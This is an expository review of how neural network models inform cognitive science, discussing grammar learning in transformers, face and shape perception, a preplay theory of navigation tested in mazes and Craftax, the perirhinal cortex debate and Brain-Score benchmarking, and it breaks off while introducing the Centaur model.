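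| Rule | Transformer, 10 million words | Word counter, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | Older children in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 56 | 61 | 54 | 80 (up to nearly 6) |
| Reflexives | 53 | 45 | 65 | 89 (age 6) |
| Islands | 68 | 58 | 72 | 78 to 93 (age 4 to 5) |
| "Wanna" | 78 | 77 | 85 | No comparable figure |

The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, beat chance on every rule after training on only 10 million words. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that innate syntax is the only possible route to these rules. That seems fair for islands. But the word counter did better than the transformer on questions and about as well on "wanna", so above-chance scores on those two are poor evidence that the transformer has learned an abstract rule. The children's scores in the last column are only a rough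 guide, because they come from different tests, in which children spoke or acted out sentences. Still, the models' scores on questions did not rise with more text, while children's rose from 38% to 80% between the ages of about four and five.

Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference. Yang and colleagues also tried building in biases that might resemble a child's. They first trained some models on an artificial language with nested brackets, made the attention of others follow grammatical structure, and gave others a short memory that they lengthened during training. These changes mostly improved scores on broad grammar tests but did not consistently help with the four rules.

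A reader of Lampinen's post argued that networks need so much more data than people because they lack innate biases that people have, and that training a network is not a reasonable stand-in for evolution. The gap at child-sized amounts of text fits that view, but it also fits a possibility raised by Yang and colleagues, that speech contains useful structure current networks can't exploit. Networks' lack of vision probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since blind children learn language, though they still have other senses and people who respond to them.

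If a network masters a grammatical rule without an innate grammar, that refutes the claim that no learner could, but it doesn't show that children learn the rule in the same way. A child may have an inborn expectation about sentences that lets them learn the rule from tens of millions fewer words, and once both have mastered it, the child and the network might give the same answers.

### Faces and the shapes of objects

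There is a similar debate about vision. One region of the human brain responds especially strongly to faces, and evolution may have put it there because faces matter so much to us. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained networks on faces, on objects or on both. Networks trained on only one did badly on the other. A network trained on both developed separate systems for faces and objects without being designed to. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News (*An optimized solution for face recognition*) that they had not built anything specific to faces into the network.

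Carvalho and Lampinen point out that the brain could still have its face region from birth. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, found units that respond selectively to faces in an untrained network with randomly shuffled connections. The two findings are compatible, because responding to faces is very different from telling one face from another. But face-selective cells in a newborn animal would therefore be poor evidence of an evolved face module, and face-selective units in a trained network needn't have come from its training. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, varied the mix of training tasks to study why people see faces in things like clouds, and traced the effect to training on both faces and objects.

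The most recent of these results comes from *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026), which compared how people and networks perceive three-dimensional shape. Both saw three pictures, two of the same object from different angles and one of a different object, and had to pick the odd one out. Some objects were chairs and cars, and others were abstract shapes with no names. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, more than 300 people averaged 78.9. DINOv2, a leading network trained on separate images, scored 28.5. VGGT, a network that had learned to predict depth and camera position from several views of the same scene, scored 83.0 without training on the task.

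Problems that were hard for people were also hard for VGGT. When the researchers grouped trials by the network's confidence, people's accuracy rose from 63% in the least confident group to 92.5% in the most confident. People also took longer on problems that VGGT solved only in its later layers, but this relationship was weak after the researchers controlled for confidence (correlation 0.16).

Bonnen and colleagues see this as support for the empiricist view that perception comes from general learning applied to rich experience, without inborn knowledge of objects. Their result shows that human-level accuracy on this task is possible without such knowledge. But their claim that learning from several views is "sufficient" is too strong, because only VGGT reached the human level among the four networks of this kind that they tested. VGGT also learned from exact depth measurements, which infants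 don't receive. The comparison with DINOv2 doesn't isolate the effect of the extra views, because VGGT contains DINOv2 as its first stage and adds layers, data and a different way of reading out the answer. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to train two copies of one network on the same scenes, one with several views of each scene and the other with a single view.

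## Models that perform the same tasks as people in large, varied worlds

Carvalho and Lampinen want cognitive scientists to build their theories around task-performing models, which take in the same stimuli as the participants and do the task themselves. VGGT, for example, does the odd-one-out task from the same pictures that people see, while the slot-machine equations can't take in pictures.

Carvalho and Lampinen's programme starts in the usual way, with a theory and a simple, controlled task. Researchers then use the same model to predict behaviour in steadily more natural tasks, and revise the theory where its predictions fail. They must set the model's parameters before each test, and the test must include situations that are new to both the model and the participants. They also keep the simple tasks, because a good model has to work on those too. Carvalho and Lampinen compare current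 practice to studying the heart only in people who are lying down. The measurements are reliable, but they leave out exercise and stress, which hearts evolved to handle.

Researchers can make a task more natural by widening a feature it already has, for example by adding the many kinds of object people meet every day to a test of object recognition. They can also add a feature that might matter, for example by collecting judgements of spoken sentences as well as written ones. Carvalho and Lampinen, unlike Brunswik, don't insist that each situation be as common in the experiment as it is in life. They also recommend combinations that never occur in nature, because ordinary samples contain few of the rare cases that reveal how a system works. Choosing which features to change is harder. In the trolley problem, the feature that matters could be the number of people, the way they might die or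 the time allowed for the decision, and Carvalho and Lampinen admit that even an expert may overlook it.

One proposal is that a theory should have two parts. The first is a model that performs the full range of tasks and reproduces people's behaviour on them. The second is a reductive explanation, which accounts for the model's behaviour in terms of a few simpler mechanisms, principles or properties of its data. Researchers need the model to know whether the explanation would work on the real problem, and they need the explanation because the model alone is just a second complicated system to explain.

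Lampinen and others found that people and language models make similar mistakes on logic problems. Both are swayed by whether a conclusion is believable, even when asked only whether it follows from the premises. Their explanation is that some conclusions hold far more often than others in ordinary experience, so a system that learns to predict the world will come to favour them.

Carvalho and Lampinen want explanations, so they prefer theory-driven models to networks trained only to reproduce experimental data, such as Centaur. They think such networks could still help researchers design experiments.

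### Finding a place you have only passed

Their main example is how people reach new goals. Suppose a woman walking to a café passes a side street and sees a grocery shop at the end of it. A week later she needs groceries and goes straight there, although she has never walked down that street.

She could be planning, which means imagining possible routes on a mental map and choosing one. Planning works for any goal on the map, but it takes time. Or she could be using stored predictions, which are quick to look up but may not cover the new goal. Successor features are a flexible kind of stored prediction:

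ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …]

Here s is the place she starts from and a is the action she takes, such as turning north. The list φ records what she finds at each later place, and E means the average over what might happen. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant finds count for less. To get the value of an action for a new goal g, she multiplies each prediction by how much she now wants that thing, and adds up the results:

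Q(s, a, g) = ψ(s, a) · w_g

As an invented example, let γ be 0.9. Turning north takes her past a bakery on the second step and to the café on the fourth, so the predictions for north are 0.90 for the bakery and 0.73 for the café. Turning south takes her past another bakery on the fifth step, so the bakery prediction for south is 0.66. If she wants bread, she turns north without working out a route. But the prediction for the grocery shop is zero in both directions, because she has never reached it.

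Earlier research found that successor features explain how people reuse old behaviour for new tasks, but it used a world of only 13 locations. Carvalho and Lampinen point out that planning in such a small world is so easy that it looks the same as retrieving a stored answer. Telling the two apart requires a world where planning takes noticeable time and some goals lie off the routes people have practised.

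Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025), in *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, propose that people do the planning in advance and store the result. They call this multitask preplay. Their artificial agent works as follows:

1. The agent pursues one goal, such as the café, and stores its route in memory.
2. Later it replays part of the route. At each point it picks other goals within reach, such as the grocery shop.
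3. It simulates going to each of those goals, for up to 15 steps in a maze.
4. It uses the simulated steps to train a neural network that gives a value to every action, for each place and goal.

The training resembles the slot-machine rule, which moves an estimate towards the latest reward, r. In a maze most steps earn nothing, so the agent adds the discounted value of the best next action:

target = r + γ × max Q(next place, next action, goal)

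Suppose again that γ is 0.9 and that reaching the shop is worth 1. The last step gets a value of 1, the step before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. Once the agent has stored these values, it can walk to the shop by choosing the step with the highest value at each corner.

The agent also learns about the shop from its real walk to the café, but it chose most of those steps to reach the café. Carvalho and colleagues therefore stop the agent from passing value back through a step that it wouldn't have taken to reach the shop. They also lower the values of actions that the agent has never tried, which it might otherwise keep overrating.

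### Mazes and a mining game

Carvalho and colleagues tested the theory in a series of maze experiments, each with 100 people. Participants saw the whole maze from above and steered a triangle to objects in it. After practising the routes to some objects, they had one attempt at reaching a new object near a practised route. They repeated this in four rotated versions of the maze.

In the first experiment, people could reach the new object by a practised route or by a shorter new one. They reused the practised route 62% of the time, and when they did, their first keypress came about 19% sooner. This is hard to explain with a pure planning theory, which predicts that longer routes take longer to plan. It is also hard to explain with successor features, which almost never got the agent to the new object, even with added predictions about which objects it would pass close to.

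In the second experiment, a shortcut opened after practice, cutting the best route from 61 steps to 55. People still took the old route 63% of the time, and the preplay agent did so 99.5% of the time. The comparison also included two planners that search for a route on the spot. Breadth-first search, which explores in all directions at once and finds the shortest route, never took the old route. Depth-first search, which follows one route until it gets stuck and then backs up, took it 39% of the time.

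Carvalho and colleagues consider preplay the best match because both people and the preplay agent usually reused the old route. But people reused it 63% of the time, which is closer to depth-first search's rate than to preplay's. The preplay agent reuses the route much too consistently. A rule for noisy choices, like the choice sensitivity in the slot-machine model, might make its rate match people's. The 63% could also be an average over two groups, one that always reuses routes and one that plans, which is the kind of mixture Newell warned about.

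The response times are better evidence for preplay. In the first experiment people chose their own routes, so those who reused a route may have differed from those who didn't. In later experiments, the researchers chose the starting points:

| Starting point | Compared with | First response sooner by about |
|---|---|---|
| Partway along a practised route, 56 steps from the new object | A new place, 44 steps away | 6% |
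| Where a practised route passes near the object, which people knew they would have to find | A new place, equally far away | 10% |
| The same, but people didn't know which object they would have to find | A new place, equally far away | 16% |
| Where a practised route passes farther from the object, which people knew they would have to find | A new place, equally far away | 16% |

In the top row, people responded sooner even though their route was 27% longer, which fits the idea that they had already worked out how to get from the practised route to the object. However, every comparison sets a familiar starting place against an unfamiliar one, and people may need a moment to get their bearings in a part of the maze where they have never been. Advance notice of the object didn't increase the advantage. Carvalho and colleagues take this to mean that people rehearse nearby goals automatically,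 but we would also expect it if the advantage came from starting in a familiar place. A better test would compare two equally familiar starting places, only one of which had the new object nearby during practice.

The researchers call their evidence indirect and suggest tracking people's eyes or scanning their brains. They concede that each experiment might have its own explanation, such as a reluctance to risk an unknown path, but argue that preplay explains the results of all the experiments.

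The study then used Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Participants learned to find two kinds of precious stone in a large landscape, and then had to find a third kind that had been visible near one of the others. During practice they saw a map of the whole world, but in the test only their immediate surroundings. With 100 people in each condition, participants reused a practised route 67% of the time, whether or not they had known which stone would come up. The preplay agent found the stone 97.5% of the time and reused a route 99.3% of the time, while the successor-features agent never found it.

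In an open landscape it isn't obvious what counts as the same route, and the researchers had not preregistered their measure. As a check, they had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare pictures of the routes, which gave a figure of about 64%. The comparison in Craftax didn't include a planner, because the researchers knew of none that could find a new object from such a limited view without being given the layout of the world. The Craftax results therefore show that preplay works in a bigger world and that people still favour old routes there, but they don't rule out that people were planning.

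One strength of the study is that the researchers didn't fit the agents to human behaviour. They chose each agent's settings by how well it learned the practice tasks, so its choices in the test were real predictions. However, "the same model" here means the same learning method, because the researchers trained new networks for Craftax and searched again for good settings. They also gave the preplay agent a perfect copy of the world's rules for its simulations, whereas people have to learn how a world works.

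### An old dispute about perception and memory

Carvalho and Lampinen's other main example concerns the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of each half of the brain. In the 1950s, surgeons removed it from several patients with severe epilepsy, who could then no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. Their perception seemed intact, so researchers concluded that the region was for memory. Around 2000, studies suggested that one part of the region, the perirhinal cortex, also helps people tell complicated objects apart. People with damage there did badly on some odd-one-out tasks but well on others.

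According to Barense and Lee (2021), in *Perception and memory in the medial temporal lobe*, each side of the debate over whether this region supports perception as well as memory could explain away the other's results. Sceptics blamed patients' failures on hidden memory demands in the task, while proponents said that patients succeeded because the objects were too simple. Nobody could measure how complicated the objects were.

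Tyler Bonnen, Daniel Yamins and Anthony Wagner (2021) settled much of this by running the pictures from 30 old experiments through a vision network whose responses resemble activity in the ventral visual stream, the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. Each trial had an odd one out, and they counted the picture whose response was least similar to the others as the network's choice. If the network could choose correctly, the ventral stream should be enough for the task.

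The network solved the tasks in 14 of the experiments almost perfectly, so those experiments couldn't show whether the perirhinal cortex was needed. Researchers on both sides of the dispute, including Barense, had run them. In 14 others, the network had trouble. The worse it did, the worse people with perirhinal damage did, while people without damage did better than the network. The patients' results had looked contradictory because researchers had used the word "complex" for very different pictures.

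Bonnen and Eldridge applied the method to monkeys in *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023). Eldridge had earlier found that monkeys without a perirhinal cortex were as good as others at sorting pictures that blended cats with dogs, and had concluded that the region plays no part in perception. The network sorted the pictures about as well as both groups of monkeys, so the task could not have revealed a role for the region. The network's choices matched the monkeys' very closely when averaged over similar blends, but on single pictures the monkeys' choices resembled one another's more than the network's.

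The method's result depends on the network used, so Barense and Lee go too far in calling it "completely objective". A network might fail a task because of its own weaknesses, and the task would then wrongly seem to need more than the visual pathway. Networks can differ greatly. For example, VGGT matches people on three-dimensional shapes where DINOv2 fails. The comparison with patients is therefore essential, because it shows that the older network fails where people with perirhinal damage fail, which would be a strange coincidence if its failures came only from its own weaknesses.

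This case supports task-performing models more strongly than it supports natural settings. Most of the progress came from using a model that could process old laboratory pictures, instead of relying on a psychologist's judgement of how complex they looked.

### Building a model for each situation

Nobody can know in advance everything that could matter in ordinary life, as a researcher can in a maze. Someone predicting a friend's canoe race may have to consider her strength, an old oar, the wind or an argument at breakfast. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* that people build a small mental model for each situation, which includes only what seems relevant.

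The system does this in two stages. First, a language model reads a description of the situation, adds background knowledge (stronger athletes tend to row faster), works out which factors affect which others, and writes all this as a short program. The program can then simulate the situation with random values for unknowns, such as each rower's strength and effort.

In the second stage, the system runs the program many times and discards every run that contradicts the information it was given. If Elaine won with an old oar, it discards the runs in which she lost. She is strong in most of the remaining runs, and her predicted chance of winning her next race is the share of those runs in which she wins it. The answers are consistent with one another because they all come from the same runs.

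Wong and colleagues compared the system with people on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the first experiment, 78 people read full explanations of how each sport worked. In the second, 80 people had to fill in most of the explanation themselves. In the third, 20 people invented new details, such as injuries, and another 20 made predictions that took these into account. In all three, the system matched people's judgements better than the same language model answering on its own, whether or not that model wrote out its reasoning. The system's answers were about as similar to people's as half the participants' answers were to the other half's.

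This comes close to what Newell asked for in 1973, a program that reads a description of a task and works out how to do it. A theorist who writes a new model for every task can adjust each one to fit, but here the system writes the models. However, the researchers gave it worked examples from the other two sports. The language model, Llama-3.1-70B, is far weaker than those of late 2026, and a newer one might do as well without writing a program.

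The system gives a clear account of how people might draw consistent conclusions once they have decided what matters. That first step is left to the language model, and nobody has reduced the model's choices to a simpler mechanism. By Carvalho and Lampinen's standard, Wong and colleagues have a task-performing model and about half of a reductive explanation.

### Generated pictures and game worlds

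Rust and Movshon defended artificial stimuli because the features of a photograph all change together. Software can now separate some of them. Robert Geirhos and colleagues used a neural network to make pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on ordinary photographs tended to classify these pictures by texture, while people classified them by shape. This difference is hard to see in tests on ordinary photographs, because things shaped like cats nearly always have a cat's fur.

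The pictures also led to studies which found that human visual cortex seems to represent texture more than shape, so people's preference for shape probably arises at a later stage. John (2025) reports in *Leveraging Modern AI to Catalyze a New Era* that generative AI now gives researchers nearly as much control over realistic images as they used to have over simple ones.

Games give researchers similar control over what people do. For the Craftax experiment, the researchers generated 100 landscapes and picked four in which lava or water left two separate routes to the stone. The landscapes varied, but the researchers could test the same prediction in each.

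Until recently, such experiments were difficult to run online, because most machine-learning worlds run in Python on a server, while web browsers run JavaScript. If every keypress had to travel to the server and back, the game would lag. *NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that computes the result of every possible next action in advance and sends them all to the participant's browser. When the participant presses a key, the browser immediately shows the matching result and records the exact time of the keypress. This works well for games with few possible actions, but is less practical when there are many or when movement is continuous. The tool also supports at most two players. Even so, it lets psychologists run online experiments in more than 50 existing worlds.

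One study with the tool shows why scores aren't enough. People played a cooking game with two artificial partners, one trained with a noisy copy of itself and the other trained with itself in millions of different kitchens. People completed more games successfully with the first, but they rated the second as more adaptive and more human-like, and it bumped into them less.

Fixed rules generate the landscapes in Craftax. Carvalho and Lampinen point out that generative AI can also produce photorealistic virtual worlds, which would allow much more variety. An experiment like theirs would need such a world to stay the same when the participant looked away, because the participant can't reuse a route if the walls have moved.

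### What critics say about the programme

The reader who defended simple experiments in reply to *What cognitive science can learn from AI* seems to be a vision researcher, since the reply quotes the reader's own article on human vision in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The reader adds that if changing an artificial shape affects people and a network differently, the network must recognise objects differently from people, however well it does on photographs.

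This is right, and Geirhos's pictures are a good example. But a lifetime of experience doesn't help distinguish two theories that make the same prediction about the task. The adults who explored the world with 13 locations had that experience too, and their behaviour still couldn't show whether they were planning or remembering.

The objection applies more strongly to the models. A person enters the maze after years of finding their way around towns and buildings, while the preplay network starts untrained and learns only about mazes. If rich experience changes how a system generalises, as the training experiments suggest, then Carvalho and Lampinen's main example doesn't yet meet their own standard. They acknowledge the related problem that models like this usually use a single round of training to stand in for evolution, childhood and practice at the task.

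The reader also lists properties of human vision that any model has to explain. For example, we don't notice the blind spot in each eye, we move our eyes about three times a second, and we can hold only about four things in visual memory. A researcher can study any one of these without building a complete visual system. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but sometimes the parts are hard to separate. Researchers argued for two decades about what the perirhinal cortex adds to vision because they had no model of what the rest of the visual system could do without it.

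The reader accepts that if one model works only on artificial stimuli and another does better only on natural ones, "both models are deficient". Carvalho and Lampinen also want a model to pass both kinds of test. The two sides disagree mainly about which kind to work on first.

Craftax differs from natural life. Its players look down on a landscape of squares, want one stone at a time and earn a bonus for finding it within 20 seconds. The researchers gave them the tools they needed and cleared some obstacles so that the game would be quick to learn. Compared with the mazes, Craftax adds a larger world, more objects and a limited view. That is progress for a theory about finding new goals, but it doesn't show that people rehearse errands as they walk through a city. As a next step, Carvalho and colleagues suggest Habitat, a simulator that contains scans of thousands of real homes, where people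 and agents could look for mugs or prepare food.

It is harder to answer the objection that this approach takes more computing power and technical skill than most psychology. Carvalho and Lampinen admit that it does, and they hope laboratories will pool these resources. With NiceWebRL, psychologists don't have to learn JavaScript, but somebody still has to train the agents. In the preplay study, each search for an agent's best settings meant trying 50 combinations. A small laboratory can more easily contribute an experiment that exposes a weakness in other people's models, as long as those models are available in a form it can test.

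## Shared benchmarks that compare models with people and brains

A laboratory that wants to expose a weakness in someone else's model needs a test that the model's builders will accept. Machine learning has had such tests for decades. Carvalho and Lampinen trace them to 1959, when Highleyman and Kamentsky assembled a set of letters and digits for machines to read and split it into one part for training and another for testing. Many researchers nevertheless kept working on problems they had defined themselves, which made their methods hard to compare.

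Common data sets let researchers compare very different methods fairly. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1998, came with fixed training and test parts. ImageNet did the same for photographs, with more than a million pictures in a thousand categories. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet performed well on ImageNet, at a time when many researchers doubted that such networks were worth pursuing. By the last ImageNet competition in 2017, 29 of the 38 teams were more than 95% accurate, although the rules allowed five guesses per picture.

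In theory, a test set should become less reliable as researchers reuse it. Suppose a network correctly names 80% of pictures in general, and the test has 10,000 of them. Chance alone moves its score by about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. If researchers try 1,000 variations that are no better than the original and whose errors are independent, the luckiest will score about 81.3%. If they then build on that variation and repeat the process, they will gradually fit the network to the quirks of the test.

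Machine-learning researchers reused their test sets constantly, yet their models kept working on new data. Carvalho and Lampinen partly attribute this to what Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht call the leaderboard principle: researchers usually publish and build on only large improvements. If everyone ignores gains of less than two points, then 1,000 variations whose smaller gains came from luck are all discarded.

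### Who sets the homework

Researchers can unknowingly design tasks that favour their own methods, which Lampinen calls setting their own homework. Carvalho and Lampinen's example is a classic control problem in which a program has to swing a pendulum upright. Researchers working on Q-learning, the family of methods that the preplay agent's update rule comes from, cut the task into short episodes and started each one from a random position. A program that sometimes starts near the top can experience success without having to discover how to get there. The changes therefore hid how poorly Q-learning explores compared with policy gradient methods, which adjust the program's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action.

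Carvalho and Lampinen therefore recommend changing either the task or the model while keeping the other fixed. In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, Lampinen admits that he has too often designed a test alongside the algorithm he expected to pass it. The preplay study has the same weakness, because the same team proposed the theory and designed the mazes.

The rule is awkward for psychologists, who design new experiments because existing ones don't test their hypotheses. Carvalho and Lampinen suggest that a researcher who thinks current models are wrong should first publish an experiment on which those models fail, and only then start work on a better model.

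### How Brain-Score works

*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to bring common tests to the study of minds and brains. It ranked vision networks by how well they predicted brain recordings from monkeys and the mistakes people make.

The recordings came from two macaques that viewed 2,560 greyscale pictures of objects such as cars, faces and fruit pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. Electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4, a middle stage of the ventral visual stream, and 168 in inferior temporal cortex (IT), near its end. For the human data, 1,472 people saw a picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had contained.

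No unit in a network corresponds to a particular neuron in a monkey. Even two brains don't match neuron for neuron: according to *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), one person's neocortex can have up to twice as many neurons as another's. Brain-Score therefore predicts each neuron from a weighted sum of the network's activity:

predicted firing = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

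Each x summarises part of the network's response to a picture, and each w is a weight. The researchers fit the weights on some of the pictures, use those weights to predict the neuron's firing for the rest, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured firing. They take the median over all the neurons in a region and report the score of the network's best layer.

A neuron doesn't fire identically each time the monkey sees the same picture, so even an excellent model can't predict it perfectly. The monkeys saw each picture about 50 times. To estimate a noise ceiling, the researchers split these repeats into halves and measured how well the halves agreed. These were the results for DenseNet-169, the winning network:

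| Part of the test | Score | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| V4 neurons | 0.663 | 0.892 |
| IT neurons | 0.606 | 0.817 |
| Human choices | 0.378 | 0.497 |
| Overall (average) | 0.549 | |

Schrimpf and colleagues reported the neural scores beside their ceilings. Later work, such as *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024), divides each score by its maximum possible value. Doing the same with Schrimpf and colleagues' IT score gives 0.74.

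The 74% score means that a weighted sum of the network's activity can recover much of the pattern of firing in a monkey's visual cortex, not that the network is 74% like that cortex. The score is measured on new pictures from the same collection, so it tests generalisation to fairly similar stimuli. The behavioural score measures whether the pictures that are hard for people are also hard for the network. A network that never made a mistake could not get full marks, because people make mistakes.

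### Good predictions and failed experiments

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that such scores are poor evidence that a network sees as we do. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time shown on a mechanical clock, although the two work in completely different ways.

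Rust and Movshon warned that the features of photographs change together. A network that uses texture could therefore predict the response of a neuron that uses shape. The monkey experiment varied the size, position and angle of its objects, but the Brain-Score researchers averaged over these variations, which discarded the information about how the network or the monkey handled each one.

Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of cats with elephant skin are the clearest example of a test that separates shape from texture. Each picture has two defensible answers, cat for the shape and elephant for the texture. Among responses that gave one of the two, people chose the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, chose it about 22% of the time, even though it is good at naming ordinary photographs.

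The same network chose the shape about 81% of the time after training on photographs that the researchers had repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue. So this kind of network can use shape, and the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. But the original ResNet-50 is a bad model of how people recognise a cat, however well it correlates with IT.

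Bowers and colleagues claim that deep networks "account for almost no results from psychological research". According to Carvalho and Lampinen, Bowers and colleagues cite nine experiments in which the networks failed to behave like people when shown specially designed pictures.

The Brain-Score researchers and several allies replied in *Let's move forward* (DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, 2023). They complained that Bowers and colleagues had rejected the leading models without producing alternatives and had called for a separate model of each phenomenon. They also said they were adding new comparisons between models and people to the benchmark. Carvalho and Lampinen report that these included many of the picture sets from the experiments Bowers and colleagues had cited. They treat the episode as an example of how the field should work, in which a failure found by one side becomes a test for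 every later model.

In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues said that the reply had addressed none of their concerns, and denied that they wanted to abandon neural networks. Lampinen's reader quoted this article.

Bowers and colleagues' best point is that Brain-Score can penalise or exclude a model that explains something about human vision. A model called JIM recognises simple line drawings and explains why people are sensitive to how an object's parts fit together, but it can't process photographs, so it would get a low Brain-Score or none at all. Bowers and colleagues think models should be judged by whether they explain experimental results, and that the ability to recognise photographs is a bonus. That seems right for a theory of one property of vision, but not for a theory of vision as a whole.

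### Do better networks still make better models of the brain?

In the 2018 ranking, networks that were better at ImageNet also had higher Brain-Scores, but only up to about 70% accuracy on a single guess. Above that there was no significant relationship. PNASNet, the most accurate network at 82.9%, ranked 13th on Brain-Score.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that the relationship has since reversed. They tested hundreds of public networks, 111 of which were as accurate as people. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that beats people at ImageNet, predicted IT no better than a small network from 2019. They also had people mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts that affected each network's decision. Agreement rose with accuracy at first, then dropped steeply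 as the more accurate networks relied on things like backgrounds and watermarks.

These networks differ in design, training data and much else, so the comparison can't show that accuracy itself causes the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf had more control, because they trained over 600 networks themselves. They summarised the results with two curves, where C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

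neural score = 0.48 − 0.55C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06)

Raising C from a million to 100 million increases the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.45, but it increases the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.54. Gokce and Schrimpf predict that the behavioural score will approach a perfect match as networks grow. By their formula, though, a behavioural score of 0.9 would take roughly 10³² operations, far more than anyone has used to train a network.

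In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found the same levelling-off across eight sets of recordings, including human brain scans. The curve they fitted can rise and flatten but can't fall, so it is a weak test of Linsley and colleagues' claim of a decline. Both groups agree that more of the same training no longer helps much.

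Training networks with information from people and brains does help. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of pictures that people had marked, which also improved the networks' predictions of activity in inferior temporal cortex (IT). Gokce and colleagues alternated ordinary training with training on brain recordings and got moderate gains, which carried over to other data sets. One noisy set of recordings was an exception.

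The largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the weights that connect the network to the brain. A leaderboard score can therefore rise a good deal while the network, which is supposed to be the theory, stays the same.

The ceiling may also be set at the wrong level. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a model against the differences between individuals. Researchers measure how far each animal's brain activity differs from every other animal's, then how far the model's activity differs from each animal's. The model passes if it differs from the animals no more than they differ from each other. A complete model must also pass on behaviour.

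By this standard, networks already match the classic IT recordings about 90% as well as monkeys match each other. The plateau may therefore partly mean that we have little left to learn from these pictures. In other regions, such as the dorsomedial frontal cortex, models remain far behind.

A weakness of the proposed test is that it is easier to pass when there are fewer animals, because a model passes if a statistical test finds no difference. The original Brain-Score recordings came from two monkeys, so there was only one pair of animals to compare.

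More than one model might pass a benchmark anyway. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that many distinct models match the brain equally well. It proposes the stricter criterion that a model of one brain region should also reproduce that region's pattern of similarity to other regions. For instance, if activity in IT resembles activity in V4 more than activity in an earlier area, activity in a model of IT should also resemble V4 activity more.

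### A benchmark that keeps growing

Carvalho and Lampinen want other parts of cognitive science to build "dynamic meta-benchmarks", collections of tests to which researchers keep adding. For object recognition, one test might check whether a model uses shape or texture, another whether it uses local details or the overall outline, and a third how it uses the surrounding scene. Anyone who finds a failure adds the experiment that exposed it, and new models then have to pass that test as well as the old ones. This is close to what Newell wanted from a single program.

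This requires data and code that other people can use. A 2018 study by Hardwicke and colleagues appears to have found that 38% of data sets were not reusable, and that the researchers could reproduce the numbers in 31% of articles (11 of 35) without the authors' help. They reproduced another 11 with help, so the problem is real, but much of it is missing information rather than wrong results. Carvalho and Lampinen cite the study for slightly different claims, that 38% of code was unusable and only 31% of workflows could be reproduced. They suggest letting people load the data with one line of code, putting each model in a single file, and giving all models a common interface so that old ones can be rerun on new tests.

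People still have to choose which tests a benchmark includes. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, favour including almost any relevant test, but acknowledge that the people willing to do the work will shape the priorities. They gave all tests equal weight because any other choice seemed arbitrary. But the effect of equal weighting depends on what counts as one test. When Bowers and colleagues examined the benchmark, half of the behavioural score came from one study and half from the average of 17 conditions in another. A single one of those conditions, such as line drawings, made up 1/34 of the behavioural score, so a network could fail it completely and hardly move down the ranking.

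The ranking also affects what people work on. Schrimpf and colleagues hope it will attract engineers to brain modelling, and that experimenters will get credit for tests that every current model fails. To discourage overfitting, they suggest limiting how many scores each person can receive, estimating how well a score would carry over to new data, and continually adding tests. They would count it as a success if a model fit enough tests and still did well on the newest. These precautions matter more here than for ImageNet. The top three networks' scores in 2018 were only 0.007 apart, and the human test used 240 pictures, so the leaderboard principle offers little protection if people take small differences in rank seriously.

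A leaderboard favours prediction over explanation if it reports only an average. Suppose one network scores 0.9 on photographs and 0.3 on line drawings, and another scores 0.6 on both. Their averages are equal, although the first has a specific failure that a theory could explain. Adding Bowers and colleagues' experiments to the benchmark answers their criticism only if researchers also score the difference between conditions, which those experiments were designed to measure. The benchmark could also include models like JIM on the tests they can run, and leave the other columns blank.

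## Models trained to predict human choices

Brain-Score can rank vision networks because they all take the same images as input. Experiments on gambling, memory and planning have no common kind of stimulus, so it is hard to use one model for all of them. To solve this, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) converted the experiments into text in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They then fine-tuned a language model to predict what the participants did, creating Centaur.

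The Psych-101 data set covers 160 experiments, 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices. Each text contains one person's whole session, with the instructions followed by a record of every trial. In a slot-machine experiment, for example, a line might record that the person pressed L and got 84 points.

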